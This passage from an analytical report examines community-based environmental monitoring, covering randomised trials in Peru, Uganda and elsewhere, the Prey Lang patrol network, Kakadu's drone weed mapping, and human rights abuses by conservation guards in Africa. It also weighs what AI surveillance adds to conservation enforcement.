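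| First year, higher-risk half | 22.0 hectares | 46.3 saved to 2.3 lost |

The first-year estimate amounts to a 52% reduction, but all three intervals include zero, so the programme may have had no effect. Slough and colleagues had said in advance that they would test only for a reduction. On that test, a programme with no effect would produce a first-year reduction at least this large about 6% of the time. For the second year, the figure is 26%.

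The Rainforest Foundation (2021) announced that deforestation had fallen by 52% in the first year and 21% in the second. These are the trial's best estimates, but the percentages alone make the result look much more certain than it is.

The benefit was concentrated in communities that had been losing the most forest before the trial. Slough and colleagues found no clear effect in the lower-risk half, where there was little clearing to prevent. In the higher-risk half, most of the gain seems to have come from preventing large clearings in the worst-affected tenth of communities. A programme with a limited budget would probably save more forest by starting with the communities that are losing the most.

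The effect may have been smaller in the second year because forest loss fell in the control communities, rather than because the monitors became less effective. During that year the state ran a campaign against coca growing in the Amazon basin, which seems to have reduced forest loss in the most threatened control communities.

Monitors' reports of deforestation doubled over the first year, although they did not patrol for longer or more often. They were apparently learning where to look. Their reports alone would have suggested that deforestation was getting worse, but the satellite data suggested that the programme was reducing it. Arrest totals at Similipal can mislead in the same way.

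### New authorities in the village

The programme also changed who was responsible for the forest. In a survey after the first year, 91% of residents in programme communities could name at least one monitor. They were 22.5 percentage points more likely than residents of control communities to see monitors as the authority over the forest, and less likely to name traditional leaders.

People in programme communities offered less money to support community patrols than people elsewhere, and fewer relied on assemblies or group patrols for information about the forest. Slough and colleagues had expected the opposite, that the programme would encourage residents to act together. Residents' views on the forest's importance did not detectably change, and they went to general assembly meetings as often as people elsewhere. The researchers conclude that residents had handed patrolling over to paid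 specialists, and compare these specialists to bureaucrats.

Paying three people to patrol every month may be an improvement. They are more dependable than volunteer patrols, which suffer when everyone hopes somebody else will go. But more of what the village knows about its forest then comes through these three people, and an outside organisation pays them. Residents have to trust them to report a relative's deal with loggers as readily as a stranger's.

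### The six coordinated trials

Researchers designed the Peru trial and five others together so that they could combine the results. All six concerned common pool resources, such as forests and groundwater, which many people share and anyone can overuse. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues pooled results from 747 communities.

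| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Control communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
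| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In every country, the programme selected, trained and paid local monitors, who collected information for at least a year and shared it with residents. All the programmes used some technology, but it varied. Brazil had water-level sensors, for example, while monitors in Uganda walked forest paths and recorded cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal making.

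Slough, Rubenson and colleagues found that, on average, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction by "modest amounts". The pooled reduction was smaller than the estimate for Peru but much more certain, because it drew on many more communities. If monitoring had no effect, a result this strong would occur less than 0.5% of the time. As in Peru, the effect was largest where the resource was under the most pressure, according to Purohit's summary of the study.

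The results in Costa Rica were close to the average across the trials. In *Community-based monitoring to facilitate water management by local institutions in Costa Rica*, Bernedo Del Carpio, Alpizar and Ferraro (2021) found modest reductions in groundwater pumping and modest improvements in water quality after one year.

In each of the other five countries, at least 80% of communities carried out monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell during the year. Purohit suggests that this was because the organisations running the programme had too little presence in the villages and the instruments did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to take part if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. The Brazilian trial is therefore a poor test of how monitoring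 affects groundwater, but it does show that some communities will not adopt a programme that outsiders bring them.

### Uganda: less clearing on the paths, more next door

Villages in Uganda did adopt monitoring, but it may have made deforestation worse. In *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021) studied 110 villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. Six paid monitors in each programme village measured forest use along set paths every month. They presented the results at a village meeting and put up a poster for people who could not attend or could not read well.

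The programme had no detectable effect on overall forest use. Around the monitored paths, 0.2% of satellite pixels had lost their trees, compared with 0.4% in control villages. The difference is equivalent to about 450 square metres of forest saved per village, a small and uncertain gain. In less-monitored forest nearby, including forest beside neighbouring villages, each programme village was associated with an extra loss of about 12,600 square metres, 28 times the gain near the paths.

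Extreme losses near two villages account for much of this difference. Without those villages, the net loss is much smaller and less certain, and if private land around people's homes is also included, the overall effect is close to zero. The cautious conclusion is that monitoring moved some of the clearing but did not reduce the total.

Eisenbarth and colleagues think that fear of punishment was partly responsible. Villagers who attended forest meetings thought penalties were more likely and were more willing to scold or report a neighbour, though people who already held these views may have been more likely to attend. The researchers found little evidence that villagers had come to think breaking the rules was wrong. Someone who still wants wood but fears being reported has a reason to cut it further away.

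In Peru, where outsiders were the main threat, monitors mostly defended the community's forest against other people. Uganda's monitors instead recorded what their neighbours did in a forest where villagers gathered firewood, building poles and medicinal plants. Villagers collected the evidence and set the rules jointly with the National Forest Authority, but this government agency imposed most of the formal penalties, which could include fines and imprisonment.

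Slough and colleagues looked for the same kind of displacement in Peru by comparing forest loss in rings of land around programme and control communities. They found none, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Geography may help explain the difference from Uganda. Loreto has few roads, so loggers and settlers travel mainly by boat, and Indigenous communities occupy much of the riverbank. If one community turns an outsider away, he or she may have no equally convenient forest to go to, whereas a Ugandan villager can walk to the next village's trees.

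### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring saves 12 hectares of forest per community in each of five countries and causes an extra loss of 30 hectares per community in a sixth. The average across the six countries is a saving of five hectares per community, but a government that relied on this average could introduce the programme in a place like the sixth country and lose more forest.

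An average can also omit harm outside the area researchers measure. The Uganda trial's main village-level index of forest use did not cover the forest beside neighbouring villages, where clearing increased most. A pooled average based only on measurements from the villages in the trial would omit any clearing displaced beyond them.

Purohit reports no consistent effect on "stewardship", which combines people's disapproval of overuse with their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. Those two results are more useful to a programme manager than an average near zero, because they suggest that paid monitors can encourage or replace other people's efforts, depending on a community's existing institutions.

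### Information, pay, training and authority

The trial in Peru assigned communities to programme and control groups by lot. Programme communities received alerts, training, phones and paid patrols, and control communities received none of these. The trial can therefore estimate the effect of the whole package but not of any single part.

There is some evidence from elsewhere that alerts alone are not enough. Slough and colleagues note that research has not shown that national alert systems reduce deforestation, in Latin America or worldwide. They think one reason is that the alerts rarely reach local people who could act on them. But this does not show that Peru's monitors needed satellites. The monitors found more clearings per kilometre as the year went on, which could be because of the alerts or because they got to know the area better.

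A larger trial could send alerts to some communities, pay patrols in others and do both in a third group. Each part would probably have a smaller effect than the whole package, so the trial would need far more than 76 communities to detect these effects. It would still be worth running because the alerts are free but the phones and monitors' pay cost money.

Two of the other trials could each isolate the effect of one part of the program. In China, researchers separately varied whether monitors' findings went to residents and whether they went to the government, which helps to show who needs the information. In Liberia, researchers assigned negotiation training separately from monitoring. Neither trial can separate the effect of paying monitors from the effect of training them.

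Other trials suggest that the effect of a payment depends heavily on what it is for. Molina-Garzón, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interventions Reduce Rural Poverty While Conserving the Environment?*, reviewed 112 randomised trials in rural areas of poorer countries. Of 22 estimates of how financial support affected forests or other vegetation, five showed a significant benefit and seven a significant harm. Payments tied to conservation results generally helped, but cash without conditions could pay for clearing more land. Peru's monitors received money for patrolling, which does not fit clearly into either group.

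The Peru programme created recognised monitors but reduced residents' willingness to support joint patrols, so the review's claim that it strengthened "community-level management" is only partly right.

None of the six trials randomly assigned authority over land. Peru's communities all had titles or mapped claims before the trial began, and Uganda's villages all had management rights. The trials therefore cannot show whether monitoring would work without such rights, which many Indian villages lack while their claims are pending. A community that finds intruders on its titled land can order them to leave, but monitoring by a village without a recognised claim might only draw officials' attention to the village's own fields.

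A trial in Namibia suggests that good organisation is not enough without control over the resource. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) found that a four-year programme to help communities manage shared grazing land led to large, lasting improvements in eight of 13 measures of social outcomes and behaviour, but no benefit, or even harm, to the land, the cattle and household finances. One possible reason is that the communities could not control grazing on their land. This is an explanation after the fact, since the trial did not vary how much control they had.

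### What the trials did not measure

Peru's satellite data detect the loss of tree cover but not gradual damage to a forest that remains standing. Loggers who learned about the alerts could have cut individual valuable trees instead of clearing a patch. This would have counted as a success in the trial even though the forest was still losing its most valuable timber.

More seriously, the published results for Peru omit how often monitors received threats and whether confronting intruders led to violence. Organisers considered safety when they chose the 76 communities, but staff still judged two of them too dangerous to reach. The trial therefore provides the least evidence about the places where monitoring might be most dangerous, and monitors who live in such places cannot avoid them as programme staff can.

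Slough and colleagues also report no effects on household income. If a poor family had been earning money by letting loggers in, the programme may have saved the community's forest at that family's expense. The community might reasonably consider this fair, but its poorer members might have little say in the decision. Only five of the 112 trials in Molina-Garzón and colleagues' review measured both poverty and the environment, and those five showed no general pattern of both improving.

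A review by 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations, found more encouraging results for average incomes. *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025) covers 60 programmes for which studies had measured both environmental and human effects. Programmes that gave local people more responsibility for managing or monitoring land tended to raise incomes and increase investment in forests. The review found that only protected areas reduced deforestation, and only slightly. Most of its calculations combined fewer than ten programmes, and it calls for more research on how vulnerable groups fare.

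### What it costs and whether it lasts

Reliable cost data are scarce. Only four of the 60 programmes in 3ie's review had sound economic data, and the analyses of those four valued the benefits to people but not to the environment. The six coordinated trials each received between $150,000 and $250,000 from the British government, according to *Round III*, a page from EGAP, the research network that organised them. These were research grants, so they do not show how much a community would need to spend to keep three monitors on patrol.

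Even if the programme's cost were known, the cost per hectare of forest saved would be uncertain. If the Peru programme cost $5,000 per community per year (an invented figure), the first-year estimate would imply a cost of about $600 per hectare saved, and the second-year estimate about $1,500. If the true effect were zero, the money would have saved no forest. Spending the same amount only on high-risk communities would probably save more forest.

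Securing land rights can be cheap by comparison. In Ethiopia, locally elected committees settled boundaries in the fields with neighbours present, and 3ie puts the cost at about $1 per parcel, compared with $7 to $40 in other regions. Ethiopian farmland differs from Indian forest, but the example suggests that using local knowledge to establish land rights need not be slow and expensive.

The Peru results cover two years in which the programme was still running, so they cannot show what happens after the payments stop. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* reports that many environmental monitoring programmes of all kinds stopped working when their funding ended. 3ie reviewed a Kenyan programme after which land degradation continued and in some areas got worse.

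If residents of Peru's communities get used to leaving patrols to paid monitors, volunteer patrols may not resume when the funding ends, and the communities could end up watching their forests less closely than before. A funder could reduce this risk by agreeing with each community, before paid patrols begin, on who will pay the monitors later.

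## Prey Lang and Kakadu: who controls community monitoring

In Peru, outsiders designed the monitoring programme and brought it to the villages. In Cambodia, villagers had patrolled the Prey Lang forest for years before researchers helped them build a phone app, and the villagers decided what it would record. The government later barred them from patrolling. At Kakadu National Park in Australia, Indigenous owners also chose what a monitoring system would look for. Because they help to run the park, they could act on the results.

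### Patrols and phones in Prey Lang

More than 250,000 people live in and around Prey Lang, and most identify as Indigenous Kuy, according to Amnesty International's *Cambodia widespread illegal logging in Prey Lang* (2021). They collect resin, food, medicine and building materials there. Village groups formed the Prey Lang Community Network in the 2000s to document logging by companies that leased land from the government and often cut trees outside it.

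The network has patrolled regularly since 2009. Eight to ten people usually go out together, on foot or by motorbike, and stay within 15 kilometres of their villages. A couple of times a year, a larger group goes into the core of the forest. The patrollers carry no weapons and have trained in non-violence. When they find illegal loggers, they try to talk to them, seize their chainsaws and hand the saws over to the authorities.

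In August 2014, 34 members of the network met researchers from the University of Copenhagen for a five-day workshop. The members mapped the forest they used and listed what they wanted to record. The two sides agreed that the network would own the data and that nobody could share it without its permission. A local company then built the app on Sapelli, a platform for people with little experience of technology. Patrollers photograph what they find, such as a stump, and tap through pictures to choose a category. They can also add a voice recording. The phone attaches the time and GPS coordinates and uploads the record when it has a signal.

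Members found the first version too limited because they wanted to describe their encounters with loggers. The researchers built this and later requests into new versions. Data managers at the university checked the records and compiled quarterly reports. The network's members helped interpret the results and presented them at press conferences in the capital, Phnom Penh.

### How good the records were

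Thirty-six patrollers made 10,842 entries between February 2015 and January 2017. The data managers accepted 4,560 (42%) and rejected 1,303 (12%) for user error and 4,979 (46%) for technical faults, mostly because poor mobile coverage interrupted uploads. Excluding technical faults, they accepted 78%. The accepted share of all entries rose from 31% to 52%, even as the app became more complicated. Acceptance rates were similar for women and men, and for older and younger people.

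An entry passed if it met the managers' criteria, which is a weaker test than sending a second person to check the site. Of the accepted entries, 1,848 recorded evidence of logging and 98 recorded encounters with loggers, but only 87 recorded reports to the authorities.

The network chose not to record how much effort went into each patrol. The researchers had suggested it, but members thought it unnecessary for their purpose and hard to fit into their routine. This was reasonable for a campaign, since a photograph of an illegal timber truck is evidence regardless of the effort behind it. But it made trends hard to measure, for the same reason that raw snare counts are misleading in PAWS. By February 2017 the records showed no fall in illegal logging, but the network could not have reliably detected one without data on patrol effort.

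The project cost about $137,000 from August 2014 to January 2017, or 26 cents per hectare for the whole period across 520,000 hectares, not counting the patrollers' unpaid time. Similar monitoring by professional rangers elsewhere has cost about $4.60 per hectare per year. The network owned the data, but it depended on outsiders to maintain the app and manage the database, and was unlikely to keep using the system without outside funding.

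The researchers left patrollers' names and the locations of their entries out of the published results, because a map of the entries could have shown which villages were active. Loggers could have used that information to find the people reporting them, much as rangers could use Emogor's GPS tracks to find hunters.

### The government's bar on patrols

The government made Prey Lang a wildlife sanctuary in 2016, after pressure from the network and others. The network had offered to keep monitoring the forest in return for a say in managing it and recognition of members' forest rights. Instead, from 2020, the government barred the network from patrolling. In a letter to Hun Sen, then the prime minister, Amnesty International said that state authorities and companies had subjected Prey Lang activists to arbitrary detention and physical attacks. Environment ministry officials claimed that the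 network was operating illegally.

A government can have good reasons to restrict private patrols. When the network seizes a villager's chainsaw, the villager gets no hearing, and may be a poor neighbour cutting a few trees rather than a timber company employee. Confronting loggers is also dangerous. But these are arguments for rules, training and a complaints procedure, and they would apply to official rangers too.

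The environment ministry relies on its own patrols. VOD, a Cambodian news outlet, quoted its spokesman as saying that rangers had patrolled the sanctuary 511 times in four months, found 399 forestry crimes and sent 32 of them (8%) to court. He described the crimes as small in scale and blamed forest loss on local people's economic needs, "bad businesses" and rangers' limited capacity. If rangers lack capacity, the ministry has a reason to accept help from people who are in the forest every day.

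Donors have supported the government's monitoring. The Star's *Advanced technology sees Cambodian rangers detect almost 800 hectares of encroached forests* (2025) reports that the ministry distributed drones to provincial environment departments and satellite maps to local authorities. Departments with protected areas received more drones and equipment from NGOs and development partners. The equipment may well help rangers find clearings, but officials still decide which ones to pursue.

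People who publish their own evidence have faced official accusations and court charges. A provincial environment department accused the activist Ma Chettra of spreading false information and inciting disorder after he posted evidence of logging in another forest, Preah Roka, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Cambodian forest defenders at risk for exposing illegal logging*. A court charged the journalist Ouk Mao with incitement and public defamation after he reported on deforestation in Prey Lang, according to Open Development Cambodia's *Environment and natural resources*.

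### Prey Lang in 2026

On 6 July 2026, Hun Sen, who now heads the senate, told officials to strengthen protection of Prey Lang, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Senate President Calls for Strengthened Protection of Prey Lang Wildlife Sanctuary* (2026). Network members were patrolling in Preah Vihear province that month, though it is unclear whether the government had lifted its ban or only stopped enforcing it there.

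On 26 July a patrol met timber traders who were about to load illegal logs onto a truck. A video shows the traders insulting the patrollers and threatening to beat them, then leaving without the logs. *Prey Lang Community Members Call for Action Over Threats From Loggers* (2026), by the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO, reports that members complained to the local police the next day and were told to wait until the end of the month for a "solution". Kuth Soeum, who represents the network, wanted a proper prosecution instead of a case that officials smooth over. The provincial environment department later said that it had referred the case for prosecution.

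The patrol stopped the logs from leaving that day, so monitoring can have some effect even without official powers. But the members could not arrest anyone and had to rely on the police to protect them from the people they had reported.

Ma Chettra, who published the video, said that the loggers were relatives of environment officials. Within four days the ministry's lawyers had written to ask him to come forward with evidence, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse. Investigators would need his evidence to test the claim, but after the earlier accusation against him, he might reasonably see the letter as a threat.

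In August the environment minister, Eang Sophalleth, announced that satellite and drone images would support more court cases. He said officials can check people's claims to have occupied disputed land for years against images from that time (The Star, *Cambodia plans to use satellites and drones to gather evidence*, 2026). Old images can expose false claims and, if residents can use them too, confirm true ones, as they did for families in Madhya Pradesh. The minister also suggested legal help for people who protect forests but did not say who would qualify. This help could be valuable to the network if it covered patrollers whom officials accuse of breaking the law.

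### Forest loss before and after the bar

Prey Lang lost more than 100,000 hectares of forest between 2000 and 2019, over half of it to plantations, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Report shows 100,000 hectares of forest lost in Prey Lang*. The table gives later annual losses. The 2018 figure is calculated from Amnesty International's statement that losses rose by 73% in 2019. The percentages are based on the sanctuary's approximate size at the time.

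| Year | Tree cover lost | Share of the sanctuary's area |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 4,300 hectares | 1.0% |
| 2019 | 7,511 hectares | 1.7% |
| 2023 | 11,441 hectares | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 9,346 hectares | 1.9% |

The last two figures come from Mongabay's *Protected areas hit hard as Mekong countries' forest cover shrank in 2024* (2025). In between, 2021 set what was then the record for the century, according to Mongabay's *The truth about Cambodia's Prey Lang sanctuary*. The government enlarged the sanctuary by almost 60,000 hectares in 2023, which explains some of the increase in hectares but not the higher percentages.

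Forest loss was therefore greater after the network was barred, but it had also risen steeply the year before, while the network was still patrolling. Much of the clearing was also so large that ten villagers on motorbikes could hardly have stopped it. Mongabay's *Protected areas bear the brunt as forest loss continues across Cambodia* (2024) attributes a significant part of the 2023 loss to a Chinese-managed gold mine and an iron ore mine owned by the timber trader Try Pheap. Eco-Business' *Cambodia approves cement plant in Prey Lang sanctuary despite mining ban* reports that the government has since approved a cement factory inside the sanctuary, despite its moratorium on new mining licences there.

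The ban probably reduced what the public knew about the logging more than it caused the logging. Satellites still record cleared land, but they don't show who took the timber or which truck carried it away.

Deforestation fell in every Mekong country in 2025. *Despite a drop in deforestation in 2025, forest losses pile up* (Flynn, 2026) lists fewer wildfires, stricter enforcement and lower commodity prices among the possible reasons. With so many possible causes, even a large fall in deforestation in Prey Lang would be weak evidence about who should patrol the forest.

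### Choosing what to measure at Kakadu

Kakadu covers about 20,000 square kilometres of Australia's Northern Territory. The Bininj, some of its traditional owners, manage it jointly with the government agency Parks Australia. Before the Healthy Country project began, its researchers spent 18 months finding out what traditional owners wanted them to study, according to CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks* (CSIRO is Australia's national science agency).

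The Bininj said they had lost rich hunting areas. One cause was para grass, which ranchers introduced as cattle feed and which now chokes the floodplains. Simon Dempsey, a traditional owner and ranger, described its effects in *Keeping Country healthy in Kakadu National Park* (2020), published by NESP, the Australian government's environmental research programme. The grass kept his family from the places where they hunted turtles and stopped him from taking them onto the floodplain to teach them how to care for it. It also left magpie geese nowhere to nest.

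The traditional owners cared about whether people could reach a hunting place and whether the geese had come back, as well as how much ground the grass covered. A botanist might have measured only the grass cover. Magpie geese are food for the Bininj and a sign of "healthy country", according to CSIRO, so counting them measures something residents want more of.

### From drone footage to weed control

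Indigenous rangers direct the drones that film the wetlands, according to Microsoft, which supplied the software. People who know the area help label sample images as, for instance, para grass or geese. Microsoft's Custom Vision service uses these images to train a classifier that labels new footage. Rangers and traditional owners can then view the results to compare a place before and after they treat it, for example by burning or spraying the grass.

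Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software divides a floodplain into 10,000 squares, of which 4,000 contain para grass. It misses a tenth of these and wrongly reports grass in 5% of the others, so it counts 3,900. After treatment, only 1,000 squares contain grass, but the software counts 1,350, so it reports a 65% fall when the true fall was 75%. The rangers would still know that the treatment had worked, and a false detection would at worst waste a trip. A similar error rate in a system that detects poachers could send armed guards after innocent people.

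In the project's best-known result, the number of geese rose from 50 to 1,800 in the first year, according to The Canberra Times' *Microsoft teams up with Kakadu's owners*. The count presumably covers the trial area, not the whole park. The increase is encouraging because more geese would be expected if open water and native plants replaced the grass. But geese also move with the rain and the seasons, and it is impossible to tell from two counts, without an untreated wetland for comparison, how many came because of the weed control. The AI's contribution is even less clear, since rangers could have cleared the grass without it.

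The software made regular checks easier. NESP's final report, *Using Bininj Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country* (2021), treats the Indigenous indicators as triggers for decisions in the jointly managed park. For instance, the return of para grass to a turtle-hunting place could prompt rangers to treat it again. At Prey Lang, by contrast, patrollers could document the same illegal sawmill every month and no one would be obliged to close it.

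According to Charles Darwin University, an Indigenous steering committee governs the research, and the team developed protocols with traditional owners for using drones in culturally appropriate ways. These safeguards matter because a drone looking for geese and weeds can also film a family hunting or a place that custom closes to outsiders. It is less clear who may access the raw footage, or what would happen to it if the partnership with Microsoft ended.

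Indigenous leaders also evaluated whether the research met their priorities. Cathy Robinson, a researcher on the project, and her co-authors think this made the results more useful, though they are not neutral judges of their own project. By contrast, few of the people whom AI cameras photograph in Indian forests have had any chance to evaluate those systems.

### Paid trackers at Udanti-Sitanadi

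India's Udanti-Sitanadi Tiger Reserve also employs local people as monitors, but the forest department is in charge. About 15 trackers, including men from the Bhunjia and Kamar tribes, follow and photograph rare hornbills and tell villagers that harming wildlife is a crime. The Indian Tribal reports that one of them, Gausingh Bhunjia, walks 10 to 15 kilometres a day with a camera and earns around 10,000 rupees (presumably a month).

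Hornbills have spread from one of the reserve's ranges to four. The trackers know where the birds feed, and some have steady work as a result. But the department also planted fruit trees and protected the canopy, so it is unclear how much the trackers contributed to the spread.

The same department uses satellite images and drones to find encroachment, and cleared 850 hectares in three years. There is no sign that the trackers helped choose which land to clear, or that their photographs were used. A tracker might know that a family had farmed a plot for generations, but his job is to report on hornbills, and he could lose his income if he objected to an eviction.

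### Four kinds of control

The word "participation" covers all three programmes, although they gave local people very different powers. The table separates four of these.

| | Prey Lang | Kakadu | Udanti-Sitanadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data? | Network members | Indigenous rangers and scientists | Paid local trackers, for wildlife |
| Who controls the data? | The network, with university help | The project, under an Indigenous steering committee | Apparently the forest department |
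| Who chose the objective? | The network | Traditional owners, with scientists | The forest department |
| Who decides the response? | Members confront loggers, but the state decides on prosecution and land leases | Traditional owners and Parks Australia | The forest department |

Principles for Indigenous data governance recommend that communities own their data. Ownership protects a community from some misuse. For example, the network could stop the university from publishing a map that exposed its villages. But ownership does not give a community the power to prosecute the crimes it documents.

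The choice of objective affects who is scrutinized. In a Mongabay commentary, members of a University College London group that works with communities on Sapelli apps list abuse by forest guards among the problems communities wanted to address. A forest department would be unlikely to choose that objective for its own monitoring system. The group members also complain that outsiders often treat free, prior and informed consent as a box to tick for a project they have already planned.

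Prey Lang is strong evidence that participation alone is not enough. Its members had good local knowledge, a working app and a say in almost every part of the design, but the government could still shut them out. Kakadu is weaker evidence that sharing authority solves the problem, because its task was much easier. Nobody makes money from para grass, and it doesn't threaten the rangers. Trying to stop a politically connected mine would have been a much harder test of the Bininj's shared authority.

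### When local elites take over

Giving a village control may mean giving it to the village's most powerful people, who may take a programme's benefits for themselves or use it for their own ends. This is called elite capture. At Corbett, some of the people who wanted pictures of women in the forest were their husbands, so a committee of village men would have been a poor choice to control the cameras. In Prey Lang, environment officers suspected at least one commune council official of involvement in illegal clearing, according to Open Development Cambodia's *Prey Lang Wildlife Sanctuary*. If a monitor had to report through that official, some records might not be passed on.

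The Prey Lang network gave phones to 30 men and six women, choosing volunteers who had experience with patrols or smartphones. The men averaged 324 entries each and the women 189, so men supplied about nine-tenths of the records. If women gather different things from men, and in different parts of the forest, damage in the places they use could go unrecorded. These figures do not show that the men abused their position.

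Outside control does not remove the risk, because powerful people also influence governments. Mongabay's *They never intended to conserve it* (2020) cites sources who said that politically connected timber companies were logging the sanctuary illegally. A better safeguard is to divide the work so that the people who hold the phones are not the only ones who can see the records or decide whom to report. Uganda's village monitors, for example, presented their findings at open meetings, where neighbours could challenge them. Open meetings suit a count of stumps better than a photograph of a person, which could shame someone in front of the village before anyone had established wrongdoing.

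## What the cases share, where they differ and what AI adds

The table compares the cases. Its last column shows what anyone has established about harm to people.

| Case | Operator | Who is watched | Measure of success | Who can contest an alert | Main evidence | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett | Forest department | Anyone who passes, including women gatherers | Tiger counts | No procedure found | Fieldwork and 270 interviews | Described by residents and staff, not counted |
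| Similipal | Forest department | Anyone on a monitored trail | Arrests, guns seized, tiger counts | Suspects, in court after arrest | Official figures and news reports | Alleged, but not linked to the cameras |
| PAWS parks | Park agencies | Hunters, through the traces they leave | Places where rangers find snares | No procedure found | Field tests | Not studied |
| Uganda (EarthRanger) | Wildlife authority | People in and near parks | Convictions | Defendants, in court | Journalism and court lists | Alleged, but not linked to an alert |
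| Madhya Pradesh | Forest department | People farming or building on land classed as forest | Share of alerts that officers confirm | No procedure found for farmers | Officials' descriptions | Not studied |
| Assam | Forest department | People living or farming on land classed as forest | Hectares cleared of encroachment | Occupants, before a committee of officials | Official statements and journalists' counts | Evictions counted, but not linked to alerts |
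| US water pollution | EPA and states | Factories and sewage works | Rate of serious violations | Unclear for companies and neighbours | Simulation with real records | Not measured directly |
| Peru | Communities, with a nonprofit | Outsiders and residents who clear forest | Forest loss | Residents, within the community | Randomised trial | Not covered in the published results |
| Prey Lang | Village network | Loggers | Illegal logging documented | No formal procedure | Phone records and rights groups' reports | Threats to patrollers, one on video |
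| Kakadu | Traditional owners and Parks Australia | Weeds and geese | Geese, and access to hunting places | Traditional owners | Before-and-after counts | Not studied |

The strongest studies, the field tests of PAWS and the randomised trial of the Peruvian programme, measured snares and forest, not what happened to people. The evidence of harm comes from interviews, journalists and campaigners, without a comparison to similar places that lacked the system. Because no case has both evidence of harm and such a comparison, we can't tell how much harm any of the systems added.

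The measures of success also differ. Similipal and the Ugandan authority count people they have caught or convicted, while Peru and Kakadu measure the state of the forest or wetland. A system that measures nature can still be used against people. Corbett's cameras were there to count tigers, but men used the pictures against women.

People's existing legal standing largely determines whether they can contest an alert. The communities in Peru, which held or were seeking title to their land, received the alerts themselves, while defendants in Uganda can challenge the evidence only after rangers arrest them.

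### Abuses that needed no AI

Some of the worst reported abuse around protected areas happened without any AI. In Huntingdon, a village near South Africa's Kruger National Park, residents described helicopters flying so low that they shook the roofs and woke children, which residents took as a sign that a raid was coming. ZAM reported that one resident said security forces kicked down doors and tortured suspects for information. The geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau published this research in 2022, but some of the events were about a decade old.

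*The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia*, by Schramski, Oluka and Ngwenya, reports Mashau's survey results. In Huntingdon, 98.7% of respondents said they had experienced armed raids on homes, as did 88.7% in Justicia, another village beside the park. These are first-hand reports, and there are too many to dismiss as a few grievances. Every respondent in Huntingdon also said that suspected poachers are killed inside the park. This shows how widespread the fear is, but not how many people died, because few villagers could have witnessed such a killing. A Kruger spokesperson said that the parks agency was not aware of the allegations and that its jurisdiction ended at the park boundary.

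Kruger provides a baseline for enforcement that used technology but not AI. Schramski and colleagues write that the forces often acted on surveillance data, but do not specify what kind. *An Appraisal of Green Militarization to Protect Rhinoceroses in Kruger National Park* responds to critics of the park's military methods by pointing out that law enforcement had always been a key part of rangers' work.

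The evidence from the Congo Basin is stronger because official investigators collected it. In 2018, six communities of Baka, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people, complained about plans for a protected area at Messok Dja in the Republic of Congo. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supported the project, the conservation organisation WWF did much of the work on the ground, and the government employed the armed rangers, known as ecoguards. UNDP's *Final Investigation Report* (2020) found credible testimony of violence and threats, from government and non-governmental sources as well as from the Baka. People described guards beating men, women and children and burning down homes. One widow said her husband had been badly mistreated in prison and died shortly after leaving.

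Officially, the Baka could still use the forest, but the guards often enforced a ban and treated people who trapped small animals for food as poachers. Baka told the investigators that they had come to "feel as if we are thieves in our own forests". They felt this way without any cameras in use, though a woman at Corbett said much the same about walking past one.

The project also had a proxy problem that did not come from software. It measured its anti-poaching work by the number of patrols, seizures, arrests and convictions. The investigators found no evidence that this work was breaking up the criminal networks behind the ivory trade, and concluded that the indicators probably contributed to penalising "the easiest targets". UNDP replied that the project had run for only 16 months before its suspension, which may have been too short a time to dismantle a network.

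*Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation* (Pillay, Knox and MacKinnon, 2020) is the report of an independent panel that WWF appointed to examine its own role in six countries. The panel did not try to decide whether rangers had committed particular abuses, and it found no evidence that WWF staff had directed or joined in any. But staff in Cameroon had heard allegations of beatings as early as 2008, and WWF went on supporting the ecoguards for years without taking adequate steps to prevent or remedy abuse. At Salonga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, two investigations that WWF commissioned in 2019 found widespread allegations of murder, rape and torture by ecoguards and soldiers. WWF's action plan had led to no prosecutions by July 2020.

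WWF kept one investigation from late 2019 private, citing concern for the alleged victims' safety. The panel saw this as part of a pattern of playing down allegations, according to Mongabay's *WWF knew about rights abuses by park rangers but didn't respond effectively* (2020). WWF (2020) welcomed the panel's recommendations. Its *Year 1 implementation update* says it was hiring an independent ombudsperson and strengthening complaint procedures for the Baka.

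So removing AI would not stop this kind of abuse. Paul Renaut of Survival International, the campaign group that submitted the Baka complaints to UNDP, told Schramski and colleagues that conservationists had evicted Indigenous peoples for decades with simpler tools, such as night-vision goggles. In Renaut's view, newer technology reinforces an old strategy. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites research on information technology in poorer countries that similarly concluded that technology amplifies existing conditions. If that holds for conservation, AI will do the most harm where guards are already abusive and nobody holds them to account.

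### What AI could add

Sensors can keep monitoring an area after a patrol leaves. There is good evidence that AI extends an operator's reach, because operators such as those at Similipal and in Madhya Pradesh announce it themselves. There is no comparable evidence on whether greater reach leads to more abuse.

Cameras at Kruger's gates and along nearby roads now read the number plate of every vehicle. Reading characters from an image is one of the older uses of AI, but it lets the operator log far more vehicles than a guard could by hand. Ngwenya explains in *The green panopticon* that the system stores each plate with the time and place and flags vehicles that appeared in an earlier criminal case. Rangers, police and soldiers share intelligence through a platform called CMORE.

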